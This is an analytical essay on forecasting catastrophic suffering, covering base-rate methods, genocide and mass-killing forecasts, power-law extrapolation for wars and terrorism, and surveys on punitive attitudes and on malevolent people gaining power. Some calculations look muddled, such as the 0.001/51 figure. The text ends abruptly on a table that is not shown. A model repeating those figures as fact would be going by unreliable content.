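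For Level 3, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumptions. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* points out that the rule of succession gives a 50% chance before there is any evidence, so it would have given even odds that the first American president would resign. The Jeffreys version also starts at 50%. Applied to Level 3, both imply that someone watching the first states form should have given even odds that one of them would, within a century, cause more suffering than had ever occurred on Earth.

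A forecaster can instead start from a lower guess, perhaps one taken from a broader class of events. Suppose the guess is one in 1,000 per century and carries as much weight as one real trial. After 50 centuries without an event, the estimate is 0.001/51, or about 0.002%. That is 500 times lower than the Jeffreys figure for the same historical record.

The length of a trial can matter too. If we apply the rule of succession to 5,000 single years instead of 50 centuries, the chance for the next century rises only from 1.9% to 2.0%. With 200 industrial years instead of two centuries, it rises from 25% to 33%. Treating all yearly rates as equally likely is much more pessimistic than treating all rates per century as equally likely, and 200 years is too little evidence to offset the difference.

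A more basic problem is that there may have been no trials at all. The earlier illustrative figure for all severe human suffering so far was 100 billion person-years. The Gulag held about 1.5 million people on average, so at that size it would have needed around 67,000 years to match the total. No ruler in the past 50 centuries could have come close. If Level 3 was never technically possible, n is zero, and both formulas return the 50% that the forecaster started with.

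We then can't infer from the event's absence whether anyone would do it, just as we can't judge how merciful medieval kings were from the lack of air raids. It would be a mistake to find the zero reassuring, or to quote 25% or 50% as though either figure came from the historical record.

### Why an uncertain rate should not be compounded

A forecaster can compound a yearly rate over a longer period if the rate is known. If it isn't, compounding the average overestimates the probability.

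Suppose the chance of some event is either 1% or 0.01% a year, and we think the two are equally likely. The chance over a century is then either 63% or about 1%, and the correct answer is the average of these, 32%. Averaging the yearly rates first gives 0.505%, which compounds to 40% over a century.

The difference arises because each year without the event is evidence for the lower rate. After a century without it, the probability that the higher rate is correct falls from 50% to 27%, and the average yearly rate drops to about 0.28%. A forecaster who compounds 0.505% assumes that the average rate would stay the same, however many years passed without the event.

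The error grows with the time horizon. Over a thousand years, the correct figure in this example is 55%, but compounding the average gives more than 99%. Because the concern about Level 3 is largely about the distant future, this mistake could make an uncertain outcome look nearly certain.

*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* makes the same point about experts who put the chance of nuclear war at around 1% a year. With inputs its author considered fairly realistic, treating the yearly chance as known gave a 76% chance of war within a century, while updating it after each peaceful year gave 57%.

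This correction assumes that the rate is unknown but constant. If a new technology suddenly made a Level 3 event feasible, the absence of such events in earlier years would be poor evidence about the new rate, which the forecaster would have to estimate separately.

### A precedent from wars, famines and epidemics

The method works better where there are more cases and the definition is simpler. According to the death tolls in Wikipedia's lists, eleven wars, famines and epidemics since 1500 each killed at least 1% of the world's population within ten years. That is one every 47 years, or a chance of about 2% a year. For catastrophes that kill at least 10%, the usual approach is to extrapolate from smaller ones, among which events ten times as deadly are about a tenth as common. This gives a chance of 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years.

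With eleven events on record, the rate is only moderately uncertain, so the compounding error is small. Allowing for this uncertainty lowers the estimated chance of another 1% catastrophe within a century by only about two percentage points. The correction is larger for Level 2, which has two or three cases.

Even with this fairly good record, choosing a base rate takes judgement. The lists show many more catastrophes between 1850 and 1950 than in earlier periods, but this may only reflect better record-keeping. The decades since about 1960 have been unusually calm. Someone who thinks farming has permanently reduced famine should use a rate below 2%, but someone who thinks the long peace between great powers is ending might not.

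The definition avoids the need to judge motives, but it is a poor fit for prolonged suffering because it requires the deaths to occur within ten years. A longer list with a looser definition has 85 events, including six systems of slavery or other forced labour. None of those six is among the 17 events since ancient times that meet the stricter definition.

### How well statistical forecasts of atrocity have done

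Some researchers go beyond a single base rate and estimate the risk for each country. In the seminar paper *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling*, Ulfelder (2011) argued that such models should be more accurate than expert judgement but would never be as precise as governments want. The record since then mostly supports the claim about precision, and provides less evidence on whether the models are more accurate than experts.

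Harff's model estimates the chance that a period of instability will lead to genocide. It uses six factors: recent upheaval, an earlier genocide, autocracy, little foreign trade, the ethnic character of the elite, and an ideology that justifies persecuting or eliminating some group. If a probability of 25% or more counts as a warning, the model gave warnings for 26 of the 35 genocides, and about half of its warnings were correct. Harff built the model from these same cases, so it would do worse on new ones.

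Hazlett's main criticism was that Harff took data from different points in time for different countries. For countries that went on to commit genocide, she used the year before the genocide, and for the others, she used a time around the start of the instability. Forecasters can't do this, because they don't know in advance which year comes before a genocide. When Hazlett took all the data from the year before the instability began, the model still identified 27 of 33 cases, but an earlier genocide no longer helped to predict a new one.

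He then built a model on the idea that threatened governments use genocide as a strategy against their challengers. Its inputs include whether the instability began with a war, how strong the state is, and how far other institutions can restrain its leader. The model flagged 30 of the 33 genocides (91%), and two-thirds of the cases it flagged were genocides. In repeated tests on cases he had held back, it flagged 76% of genocides, which is a better guide to how it would perform in future.

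Later events provided only a weak test of the models. Eighteen new periods of instability began after Harff's data ended, and none led to genocide. Her corrected model would have predicted 1.4 genocides and Hazlett's 1.1, so zero is not very surprising under either. Because the test counted only new periods of instability, it left out Darfur, the best-known genocide of the decade. That genocide began during these years, but within a period of instability that had started in 1983 and already included a genocide.

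Predicting the year of a genocide is harder than predicting whether one will happen at all. Hazlett's year-by-year model produced 67 alarms, and 14 were correct. Another 17 came too early, including eight in a row for Iraq before the genocide dated to 1988 in the data. An exclusionary ideology was one of the few factors that improved predictions in every version of the model. With other factors at their average, it raised the chance of genocide in the next year of instability from 0.8% to 2.1%.

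Hazlett also found that, after allowing for the other factors, the yearly chance of genocide during instability fell from about 3% in the mid-1970s to under 0.5% in the 2000s. A forecaster using the average for the whole period would therefore have overstated the risk in the 2000s.

Goldsmith and Butcher (2017) checked a different set of forecasts, of where genocide or politicide would begin within five years. The forecasts identified between a third and a half of the cases, and correctly ruled out about 90% of the countries where neither began. Because these events are rare, most of the warnings would still be false alarms. If genocide began in four out of 160 countries, the forecasts would identify one or two of them and wrongly flag about 16 others.

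### The Early Warning Project

The Early Warning Project, run by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, has ranked countries worldwide by their risk of a new mass killing every year since 2014. In a mass killing, as the project defines it, armed groups deliberately kill at least 1,000 civilians in their own country within a year for belonging to a particular group. According to the project's account of its method, it first averaged three models, one of which drew on Harff's work. Since 2017 it has used a single model that covers killings by rebels as well as governments and forecasts two years ahead.

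The current model uses more than 30 facts about each country, such as its population, infant mortality, censorship and recent coups. It compares them with the same facts about countries where mass killings later began. A technique called elastic-net regularisation shrinks the weight of facts that add little and drops some entirely, which makes the model less likely to fit coincidences. The weights are meant to reflect correlation, not causation. For example, large countries have had more mass killings, but that doesn't mean a large population causes them.

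The Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* describes how the 2020 model would have performed in each year from 1994. Of 33 new mass killings, 21 began in countries the model would have ranked in its top 30. About six would have begun in 30 countries picked at random from the roughly 160 total. If we pick one country where a mass killing followed and one where it didn't, the model gives the first a higher risk about 85% of the time.

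It is much worse at predicting that a mass killing will happen. Countries where one followed had an average estimated risk of only 8%, compared with 3% elsewhere. Treating a risk of 4% or more as an alarm would have produced about twenty false alarms for every new mass killing. The estimates may still be accurate, since a country with a true risk of 5% should have no new mass killing 95% of the time.

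The test probably makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because the project chose its method using data up to 2015, which included the outcomes for most of these years. Real forecasts are a better test, but there are few of them. The project's team reported in *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (The Monkey Cage, 2015) that its models had ranked Egypt, Nigeria and South Sudan among the highest risks before state-led killings began there, and warned that the record was too short to judge. By the 2020 review, the project had recorded three new mass killings since 2015, and the model placed two of the three countries in its top 30.

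The average level of risk also needs checking. *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (Early Warning Project, 2024) reports that a new mass killing begins in about 1.4% of countries each year, and that its model's average risk estimate for two years is 1.6%. It calls these figures similar, but a yearly rate of 1.4% comes to about 2.8% over two years. Either the model predicts fewer new mass killings than in the past or its estimates are somewhat low.

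The newest ranking, for 2025–26, puts Myanmar first, followed by Chad, Sudan and India. The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities* gives India's estimated risk as 7.5% by the end of 2026, the highest for any country without an ongoing mass killing. So even for a country ranked fourth out of 168, the model's estimate is a 92.5% chance that no new mass killing will begin by then.

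A forecaster interested in prolonged suffering can use the Early Warning Project's method but not its numbers. The model made no forecast for Syria in 2011 and 2012, when detention and torture there were increasing, because data were missing. North Korea is not in the top 30 of the project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, although its political prison camps continue to operate. The ranking could still be accurate, because it covers new mass killings, and the camps are an old system that keeps many of its victims alive.

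## Extrapolating to a scale never yet seen

Level 3 has no past cases, but a forecaster can estimate how quickly events become rarer with size from smaller cases, and extend the pattern to sizes nobody has seen. Insurers and seismologists do this for natural disasters, and a few researchers have tried it for terrorist attacks and wars.

### Power-law tails

The pattern they usually fit is a power law. If m is the size at which the tail begins, the chance that an event in the tail is larger than x is

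P(X > x) = (x/m)⁻ᵃ.

The exponent a determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. With a = 1, events ten times as large are a tenth as common, which is the pattern mentioned earlier for wars, famines and epidemics. With a = 2 they are a hundredth as common, and with a = 0.5 they are about a third as common.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) shows how strange power-law distributions are by imagining that Americans' heights followed one, with the same average as now. One person would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Somebody measuring people in random order would see long runs of tiny people and might conclude that giants didn't exist.

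If a is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average. The average of the cases on record tends to keep growing as more cases come in, because sooner or later one of them dwarfs all the others. (Researchers write the exponent in different ways. Clauset reports a + 1, and Cirillo and Taleb report 1/a. All figures below are converted to a.)

### The September 11 calculation

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 to examine whether an attack of that size was an outlier. The next largest attack in the database killed about 500 people.

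1. They removed the September 11 attack, so that it could not influence the estimate of its own probability.
2. They chose where the tail begins. A power law fitted well for attacks that killed at least ten people, of which there were 994.
3. They found the exponent that made the observed sizes most likely, which was about 1.4.
4. They drew a new list of attacks at random from the old one, so that some attacks appeared twice and others not at all, and fitted the curve again. They did this 10,000 times to see how much the exponent depended on which attacks happened to be in the data.
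5. For each fit they calculated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths, and then averaged these chances.
6. They repeated the exercise with other heavy-tailed curves.

We can approximate step 5 by hand. The chance that one attack in the tail is large enough is (2,749/10)^−1.4, or about one in 2,600. With 994 attacks, the expected number is 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−0.38, or 32%. The full procedure gave 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 20–41%.

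The estimate depends on which curve is fitted to the tail. A single power law for all deadly attacks gives only 18%, but it predicts that 4% of attacks kill ten or more people, when about 7.5% did. When Clauset and Woodard let the power law's starting point vary between resamples, the estimate rose to 35% and the interval widened to 18–67%. Two other curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, fitted the data about as well and gave 19% and 11%. Their published range of 11–35% comes from these three estimates. They averaged over the resamples but not over the curves, because one combined figure could hide the disagreement between curves and look more precise than it was.

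On this evidence, September 11 was not a statistical outlier. But the plausible curves give probabilities that differ by a factor of three for an attack that large, even though it was less than six times the size of the next largest. A second database, which defines terrorism more broadly, gave a probability of 53%. Forecasts also depend on how many attacks there will be. For 2012–2021, the three curves gave a 4–12% chance of another attack that large if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, and a 64–94% chance if there were 10,000.

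The journal printed several discussions alongside the article. *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013) reports that some discussants doubted that attacks are independent of one another and come from a single unchanging distribution. One *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) points out that a forecaster in 1864, relying only on history, would have expected no American president to be killed in office in the next 40 years, but assassins killed three. Another discussion with the same title calls the analysis "sensible, fair and honest" but says the data show an obvious change over time.

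Clauset and Woodard agree that it would be foolish to take the assumption literally. But they argue that the pattern held for forty years, through large changes in weapons, organisations and world politics, so the assumption may be good enough for worldwide estimates over a decade or so. That argument is reasonable for the forecast they made, but it offers less support for forecasts centuries ahead.

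### War and the "long peace"

Clauset has also studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The sizes of those with more than about 7,000 battle deaths fit a power law with an exponent of only 0.53, so the tail is much heavier than for terrorism. A new war began every 1.9 years on average, at intervals consistent with a constant rate. Clauset estimates that, if both patterns continue, there is a 43% chance per century of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War, which killed 16.6 million people in battle.

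The peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before the numbers alone could show that the risk of large wars has fallen, according to Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*. Many scholars think it already has. Wars with more than about 27,000 battle deaths, the largest quarter, began every 6 years or so between 1823 and 1939, but only every 13 years between 1940 and 2003. However, Clauset simulated a world in which the risk never changes and found a 62% chance of a peace at least this long and this quiet.

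Cirillo and Taleb (2015) came to a similar view in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, using 565 conflicts since the year 1 and including civilian deaths. They estimate an exponent of about 0.67. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came every 93 years on average, but the gaps varied so much that we can infer little from sixty years without one. In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb calls the apparent drop after 1945 an optical illusion that follows any very large event.

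The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* describes a long decline in violence, had already replied to an earlier article by Taleb. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, he says he was describing the past and never claimed that a huge war had become impossible. He also cites evidence beyond the dates and sizes of wars. Conscription and military spending relative to GDP have fallen, and rich countries no longer plan wars against each other, which would be odd if the peace were only a lucky streak. A forum critique, *No peace in our time?*, criticizes both sides, arguing that Cirillo and Taleb failed to disprove the long peace, but that if the sizes of wars follow a power law, any moment outside a major war looks unusually peaceful.

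Part of the dispute is about whether to divide war deaths by world population, which makes old wars look larger and so tends to produce a decline over time. Clauset objects that doing so assumes a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled.

Failing to find a trend in 95 wars does not show that no trend exists, and Clauset says he can rule out only a dramatic change. I think Pinker's other evidence is a fair reason to lower the estimate somewhat for war between rich states. It has much less bearing on how a government treats its prisoners.

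### How much depends on the exponent

Suppose about 50 events per century each kill more than 100,000 people, roughly the rate in the list of atrocities discussed earlier. A billion is 10,000 times 100,000, so the expected number of events per century with more than a billion deaths is 50 × 10,000⁻ᵃ. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the same curve to an event size that has already occurred.

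| Exponent a | Expected number above one billion deaths, per century | Average wait | Expected number above 20 million deaths since 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 1,300 years | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 20,000 years | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.00005 | 2 million years | 0.04 |

Raising the exponent from 0.7 to 1.5 lowers the estimate about 1,600-fold. The historical record can reduce some of this uncertainty. The Taiping Rebellion killed more than 20 million people by the count used earlier, which would be surprising if the exponent were 1.5. But the record is much less useful for distinguishing between 0.7 and 1, and the estimates from those two exponents still differ by a factor of sixteen.

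Averaging doesn't remove the problem. If a forecaster gives the three exponents equal credence, the average is about 0.03 events per century, and 94% of it comes from the lowest exponent, which has the heaviest tail. The average therefore depends mostly on how much credence the forecaster gives that exponent.

Clauset made a similar extrapolation for a war with a billion battle deaths. The median wait was 1,339 years, with a 5% chance of less than 400 years and a 95% chance of less than 11,000. He told Nautilus that nobody should use such figures as predictions. He saw the calculation as a test of the model. If the present rate had held throughout history, he reasoned, such a war would probably have happened already, so the rules must have changed at some point. A simpler explanation for why no such war has happened is that the world had fewer than a billion people until about 1800.

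### From deaths to person-years

A power law with no upper limit gives some probability to wars that kill more people than exist. With an exponent of 0.7, nearly a quarter of the wars that kill more than one billion people would kill more than 8 billion, roughly the number of people alive.

Cirillo and Taleb solve this by stretching the scale of deaths so that the world's population lies at infinity, fitting the curve on the stretched scale, and then converting the results back. Stretching hardly changes the death tolls of ordinary wars, so the cap has little effect on most probabilities. With 8 billion people, it would lower the 0.08 in the table by only about 5%. But it makes the average finite. After adjusting for population growth, they estimate that conflicts that kill more than 145,000 people should average 37 million deaths each, about twice the average of those on record. The recorded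 average is lower because history has been too short to include a fair share of the very largest conflicts.

Person-years of suffering have no known cap of this kind. A regime can hold only so many people, but there may be no limit on the number of years, and if digital minds can suffer, even the number of victims has no obvious limit. When the exponent is below 1, the average depends largely on the cap. With an exponent of 0.7, a cap 1,000 times as high makes the average event about eight times as large. Cirillo and Taleb's results are nearly the same whether the population limit is 6 billion or 9 billion, but a forecaster of suffering may not know the limit to within a factor of a million.

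Death tolls can't supply the missing information about duration. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the size and length of wars are only weakly correlated (r² = 0.15). One insurgency in Ethiopia had lasted 25 years by 2008 and killed about 650 people, while the last four years of the Chinese civil war killed more than a million. Historical datasets can also hide duration by design. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) splits any conflict longer than 25 years into shorter ones. This makes sense for medieval wars that historians have grouped under one name, but the same rule would split American slavery into separate events.

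Without a list of person-years, a forecaster would have to fit the curve to rough totals for four of the cases described earlier: 120 million person-years for slavery in the United States between 1810 and 1860, 36 million for the Gulag, 6.5 million for the North Korean camps and 3,000 for Tuol Sleng. The standard estimate of the exponent is the number of cases divided by the sum of ln(x/m), where x is each case's total and m is the smallest total included. This gives 0.14 with all four cases and 0.65 without Tuol Sleng.

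With the first exponent, a system at least as large as North Korea's has about a 25% chance of reaching 100 billion person-years, the invented figure used earlier for all severe human suffering so far. With the second, the chance is about 0.2%. Neither estimate is usable, because the four cases are famous ones, small systems are mostly missing, and dropping a single prison changed the answer more than a hundredfold.

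Defenders of tail models reply that the method works even with bad data. Cirillo and Taleb randomly deleted up to 10% of the conflicts in their tail, 100,000 times over, and the exponent stayed below 1 in more than 99% of the trials. Replacing each death toll with a random value between the lowest and highest estimates also barely changed the result. This is plausible, since doubling a death toll has little effect when the tolls differ by factors of thousands. But they had 331 conflicts in the tail, and their result can't replace a list of person-years, though it is a good reason to compile a rough one.

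### When the largest events have a different cause

All of this assumes that the same processes produce both small events and the largest ones. Clauset, Walter and colleagues studied how wars since 1946 escalated. Deaths sometimes rose tenfold or even a hundredfold from one year to the next, and these jumps explain the largest wars better than a bloody start or a long duration does. Once civil wars became very large, they tended to become less intense, while wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. A curve fitted to medium-sized civil wars could therefore overestimate the number of enormous ones.

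Pinker thinks that slavery and torture follow quite different statistics from war, and doubts that even Taleb would expect a sudden, massive jump in slave auctions. He is probably right about auctions, but forced labour returned on a huge scale in the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany within sixty years of abolition in Brazil. The population of the Nazi concentration camps grew more than thirtyfold in less than six years. So detention can escalate as wars do, at least in wartime, although we can't tell from a few examples whether the distribution of its scale has a tail of the same shape.

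The causes could change more drastically at Level 3. States that ran camps for ordinary reasons might never come close to Level 3, however many of them there were, while an actor with new technology and no rivals might get there without passing through the sizes in between. The curve could therefore be too high or too low at Level 3, even if it fits the smaller cases well.

These methods may also suit only some kinds of event. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the engineer Alon Orlitsky said that mathematicians can estimate rare events when there are many comparable possibilities, such as which of thousands of cities terrorists will attack. He thought prediction impossible for an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a nuclear war next year. The data alone can't predict such an event, but "impossible" seems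 too strong, since a forecaster can still assign it a probability.

Critics often say that no curve could describe wars and atrocities because they depend on particular people. Clauset, who defends such curves, accepts that people shape specific wars but thinks the international system moderates their influence over the long run (quoted by the University of Colorado Boulder, 2018). With many states and many wars, one leader's recklessness and another's caution may roughly cancel out. A permanent world dictator would have no other leaders to offset their influence, so the outcome could depend on what one person wanted.

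## How many people want others to suffer, and whether they gain power

If the outcome could depend on what one ruler wants, a forecaster needs to know how many people want others to suffer and whether they gain power more often than everyone else. Surveys and experiments provide some evidence about how common the wish is. There is much less evidence about who gains power, partly because researchers can rarely give dictators personality tests.

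### The eternal-punishment survey

The most direct evidence is a survey reported in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. Althaus, Clare Harris and their co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the answers of the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age and met a consistency requirement. Participants estimated what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and, a few questions later, what share deserves unbearable pain forever. The two answers could not add up to more than 110%, a limit that allowed for small arithmetic errors.

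Participants rated three statements about eternal punishment on a seven-point scale. An answer counted as "consistent and concerning" if the participant agreed with a statement (5 or higher), chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this.

| Statement, in short | Met all conditions: US, UK, Pakistan | Met all conditions: China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | Agreed with the statement: US, UK | Agreed with the statement: other four countries |
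|---|---|---|---|---|
| If there is no hell, we should create one for evil people | 11–14% | 19–25% | 18–20% | 51–57% |
| I would create a system of eternal pain for the deserving | 7–11% | 16–23% | 15% | 35–52% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% | 13–18% | 39–53% |

The extra conditions removed a lot of people. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and 10.5% met all the conditions. Since the statement specifies suffering that lasts forever, about half of those who agreed with it contradicted themselves by not choosing "forever". Some may have read the statement carelessly, and others may have wanted hell only as a threat.

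Of all the participants left after exclusions, more than half said that at least 1% of people deserve unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7%. One per cent of humanity is more than 80 million people, so participants who met the conditions can't have been thinking only of a few tyrants.

Religion explains less of this than one might expect. Most participants in Britain and China were atheists or agnostics, and China was among the countries with the higher shares. Believing in hell also doesn't mean wanting to create one. A Lifeway Research poll reported by ChurchLeaders found that 59% of Americans think hell is a real place of eternal punishment, and 25% think even the smallest sin deserves damnation. Far fewer Americans wanted to create a hell, although the two samples are hard to compare. Most believers leave it to God to decide who is damned, and many would consider a man-made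 hell blasphemous.

Wanting to create hell was also correlated with other worrying traits. Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two measures rank everyone in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated, was 0.25 for sadism and between 0.26 and 0.37 for several statements meant to measure fanaticism. The highest correlation was with the view that society should always uphold the participant's core beliefs, whether or not other people agree.

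These correlations are modest. A ρ of 0.25 means that sadism accounts for about 6% (0.25²) of the variation in people's ranks on the hell question, and some of that may come from people who tend to agree with any statement they are shown. Most people who want a hell are therefore probably not unusually sadistic. They think some people deserve to suffer, which makes retributivism the more common motive in this survey.

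### How much careless answers matter

Online surveys pay people to finish, and some click through without reading. Much of the debate about this problem took place in the comments on a forum post, *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025). One commenter, Wei Dai, found a table in which a quarter of Chinese participants thought that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal pain. He thought this was so crazy that there had to be another explanation, such as random answers.

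Althaus replied that the table included almost everyone, whatever the quality of their answers. After the checks, the most punitive quarter of Chinese participants put the figure at 10% or more. Wei Dai answered that such a large drop was a bad sign, because if so many Chinese participants had been careless, the answers that passed the checks were probably also less reliable than the American and British ones.

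Harris defended the main results by pointing out that someone who clicked at random would be very unlikely to meet all the conditions. Three of the seven points on the scale count as agreement, "forever" was one of eleven options, and almost any position on the slider is 1% or more. We therefore estimate the chance at about 3/7 × 1/11, or 4%, which is well below the share in every country.

Harris also reported that the shares stayed about the same when she included everyone who had reached the questions, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. If 15% of the 1,084 careful participants met the conditions and the other 2,000 or so had clicked at random, including everyone should have lowered the share to about 8%. Since it hardly changed, most of the excluded people can't have been clicking at random. Some may have meant their answers. Others may have seen the words "evil people" and carelessly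 picked the harshest answer to every question. The conditions can't exclude people who did that, and the rule about shares that add up to more than 110% catches only those who also gave a high figure for happy lives.

Wei Dai suggested using response times to identify careless participants, but the team had not recorded them for individual questions. It did try stricter checks, which left 748 people. Their answers were similar, though somewhat less retributive.

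The differences between countries are the least reliable part of the survey. The American and British participants came from one website, Prolific, and those in the other four countries came from another, Positly, so these differences may partly reflect which site was used. Only 13% of the Pakistani participants passed the checks, the lowest rate of any country. If the six samples were equal in size, at about 180 people each, a result of 20% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points even if everyone had answered carefully.

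OscarD called the results "well above the lizardman constant", a joking name for the few per cent of people who will agree with any absurd claim in a poll. He suggested having an AI chatbot talk to the most punitive participants to see how easily they changed their minds. Nobody seems to have published such a follow-up or an independent replication. Until someone does, the 11–14% for Britain and America is better treated as an upper limit on how many people there sincerely want a hell, because most of the known problems make the figure too high.

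### What people do when they can hurt someone

In experiments, researchers can measure what people will do or give up to harm someone. Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus (2013) offered 71 participants a choice of unpleasant tasks. A little over a quarter chose to kill insects in a machine, not knowing that it left the insects unharmed. These participants scored higher on sadism, on average, than those who chose other tasks, such as cleaning toilets.

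In a second experiment, participants could blast an opponent with loud noise, and the opponent never retaliated. Some had to do a boring task first to earn the chance. Sadism predicted who would do the task, while psychopathy and narcissism did not. This is close to the test of terminal cruelty described earlier, because participants gave up a few minutes of their time to hurt someone who had done nothing to them. However, both the sacrifice and the harm were small.

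Larger studies have supported the link between sadism and aggression. David Chester and colleagues (2019) ran eight studies with 2,255 people and found that those with higher sadism scores were more aggressive towards both innocent people and people who had provoked them. They enjoyed the aggression more when they thought the victim had suffered, but they felt worse afterwards. Stefan Pfattheicher and colleagues (2021) found that boredom also makes people more sadistic, but when participants had other ways to relieve it, only those who already scored high on sadism became crueller.

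In an economic game devised by Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh (2009), two players each received some money and could destroy part of the other's without gaining anything. They destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions when they didn't have to fear retaliation. In a later version by Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann (2011), players had to pay to destroy the other's money. About a tenth did so when the victim would know who was responsible, and about a quarter did when the loss could also have been due to chance.

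Destructive behaviour therefore seems to be more common when nobody can trace it, which is a worrying sign of how an unaccountable ruler might behave. But the games measure spite more than sadism. Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald (2001) found that nearly two-thirds of players would pay to reduce others' winnings in a game where some had received unfair advantages. This doesn't show that two-thirds of people want others to suffer, because a player who destroys a few dollars may be envious, bored or curious about what the experimenter wants, and the victim is only slightly worse off.

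Most people are more careful when the harm is physical pain. Molly Crockett and colleagues (2014) offered participants money for electric shocks to be given either to themselves or to a stranger. Most wanted more money to shock the stranger than to be shocked themselves. Participants in a laboratory know that someone is watching, so they may have behaved better than they would in private. Still, the result is some evidence that only a minority of people would pay to cause pain.

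### Whether people think suffering is enough for justice

None of these victims had done anything terrible, and people may feel differently about those they consider guilty. According to *Conceptual Replications of the “Intuitive Retributivism” Hypothesis*, victims and uninvolved observers want to punish unfair treatment, and this finding is so reliable that it needs no more replication. Psychologists still disagree about why people want to punish. Some may want the offender to suffer, while others want to prevent further crimes or show that the victim matters.

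Paul Bauer and Andrei Poama (2020) tested the legal philosopher Michael S. Moore's claims that people widely make retributive judgments and that deserved suffering alone is enough to justify punishment. They described a criminal case to about 900 people in a survey and a related experiment. Their results seemed to contradict the first claim and were mixed on the second.

This seems to conflict with a survey by Althaus and his co-authors, in which more than half of participants thought that at least 1% of humanity deserves eternal pain. But Bauer and Poama's participants considered a particular case, while Althaus and his co-authors asked about "evil people" in general, and it is easier to condemn people one has only imagined as evil. The wording of the question probably affects the answer a great deal.

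*Testing the Intuitive Retributivism Dual Process Model* describes a theory in which people first react to a crime by wanting retribution, and consider the consequences of punishment only if slower reasoning overrides that reaction. If the theory is right, quick survey answers would overstate how many people still want eternal punishment after reflection. But a fanatic might reflect for years and become more certain, especially if everyone around him agreed.

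### Who reaches power

Althaus and Baumann argued that malevolent people are more likely than others to gain power. By malevolence they meant high levels of Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, which tend to occur together. People with these traits often want power more than others do, and they are willing to lie, betray allies and kill rivals to get it. Some are also charming and unusually calm under pressure. Their advantage should be greatest where politics is violent, because a scrupulous candidate who loses may be killed.

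The same traits also have disadvantages, since impulsive people get caught and ruthless ones make enemies. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé (2019) combined 92 samples, mostly from ordinary workplaces, and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely to become leaders (a correlation of about 0.07), and slightly less effective once they did. It is hard to know how well these results apply to national politics, let alone a civil war.

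Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros (2020) used experts' ratings of 157 leaders who had competed in elections around the world to compare 14 they classed as autocrats with the rest. The autocrats were less agreeable and less emotionally stable, and they scored higher on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. This fits Althaus and Baumann's view, but the study did not measure sadism. It compared autocrats with other politicians, so it can't show whether politicians in general are more malevolent than the people they govern. It also left out rulers who never face an election, such as Kim Jong Un.

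The experts had not examined any of these leaders, and judging someone's personality from a distance is unreliable. In 1964 the American magazine *Fact* asked psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, a presidential candidate, was psychologically fit for office. Nearly 1,200 said he was not, although they had never examined him. Many of them probably just disliked his politics. Goldwater won a libel suit against the magazine, and the American Psychiatric Association later declared it unethical to diagnose people without examining them.

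The problem is worse for dictators because their crimes are widely known. Frederick Coolidge and Daniel Segal assessed Saddam Hussein using a questionnaire about him filled in by eleven Iraqis whose lives his regime had affected. They concluded that he probably had several personality disorders, including a sadistic one. They may well be right, but the respondents knew about his crimes. If a ruler is judged to be a sadist because of his atrocities, his case isn't independent evidence that sadists commit atrocities.

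Opinions recorded before a ruler's worst crimes would be more useful than diagnoses made afterward. In January 1923, years before the Great Purge, Lenin wrote that Stalin was too rude to remain general secretary and should be replaced. But Lenin was complaining about rudeness and abuse of power, which are common among ambitious politicians. A forecaster would also need to know how many other officials drew similar complaints and never killed anyone.

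A similar problem affects the argument that fanatics are good at seizing power. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that most fanatics who ruled, such as Lenin and Mao, came to power through violent coups or revolutions. Hitler was an exception, but he had tried a coup first. These cases show how successful fanatics usually gained power. To estimate how often fanatics succeed, we would also have to count those who ended up in prison, in exile or leading a small sect.

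The same essay gives reasons to expect fanatics to do well, including their dedication, loyalty to one another and willingness to use terror. It also lists serious handicaps, such as poor judgment and difficulty forming broad coalitions. Its authors think fanatical and malevolent people may be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup. They worry more about how much worse the results would be if such a person gained absolute power.

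### The arithmetic of selection

Even a modest advantage can make a rare wish much more common among rulers. If a share s of the population has the wish, and each of them is k times as likely as anyone else to win power, their share among the winners is

sk / (sk + 1 − s).

With s = 5% and k = 4, this gives 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.95), or about 17%. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. All the inputs are illustrative.

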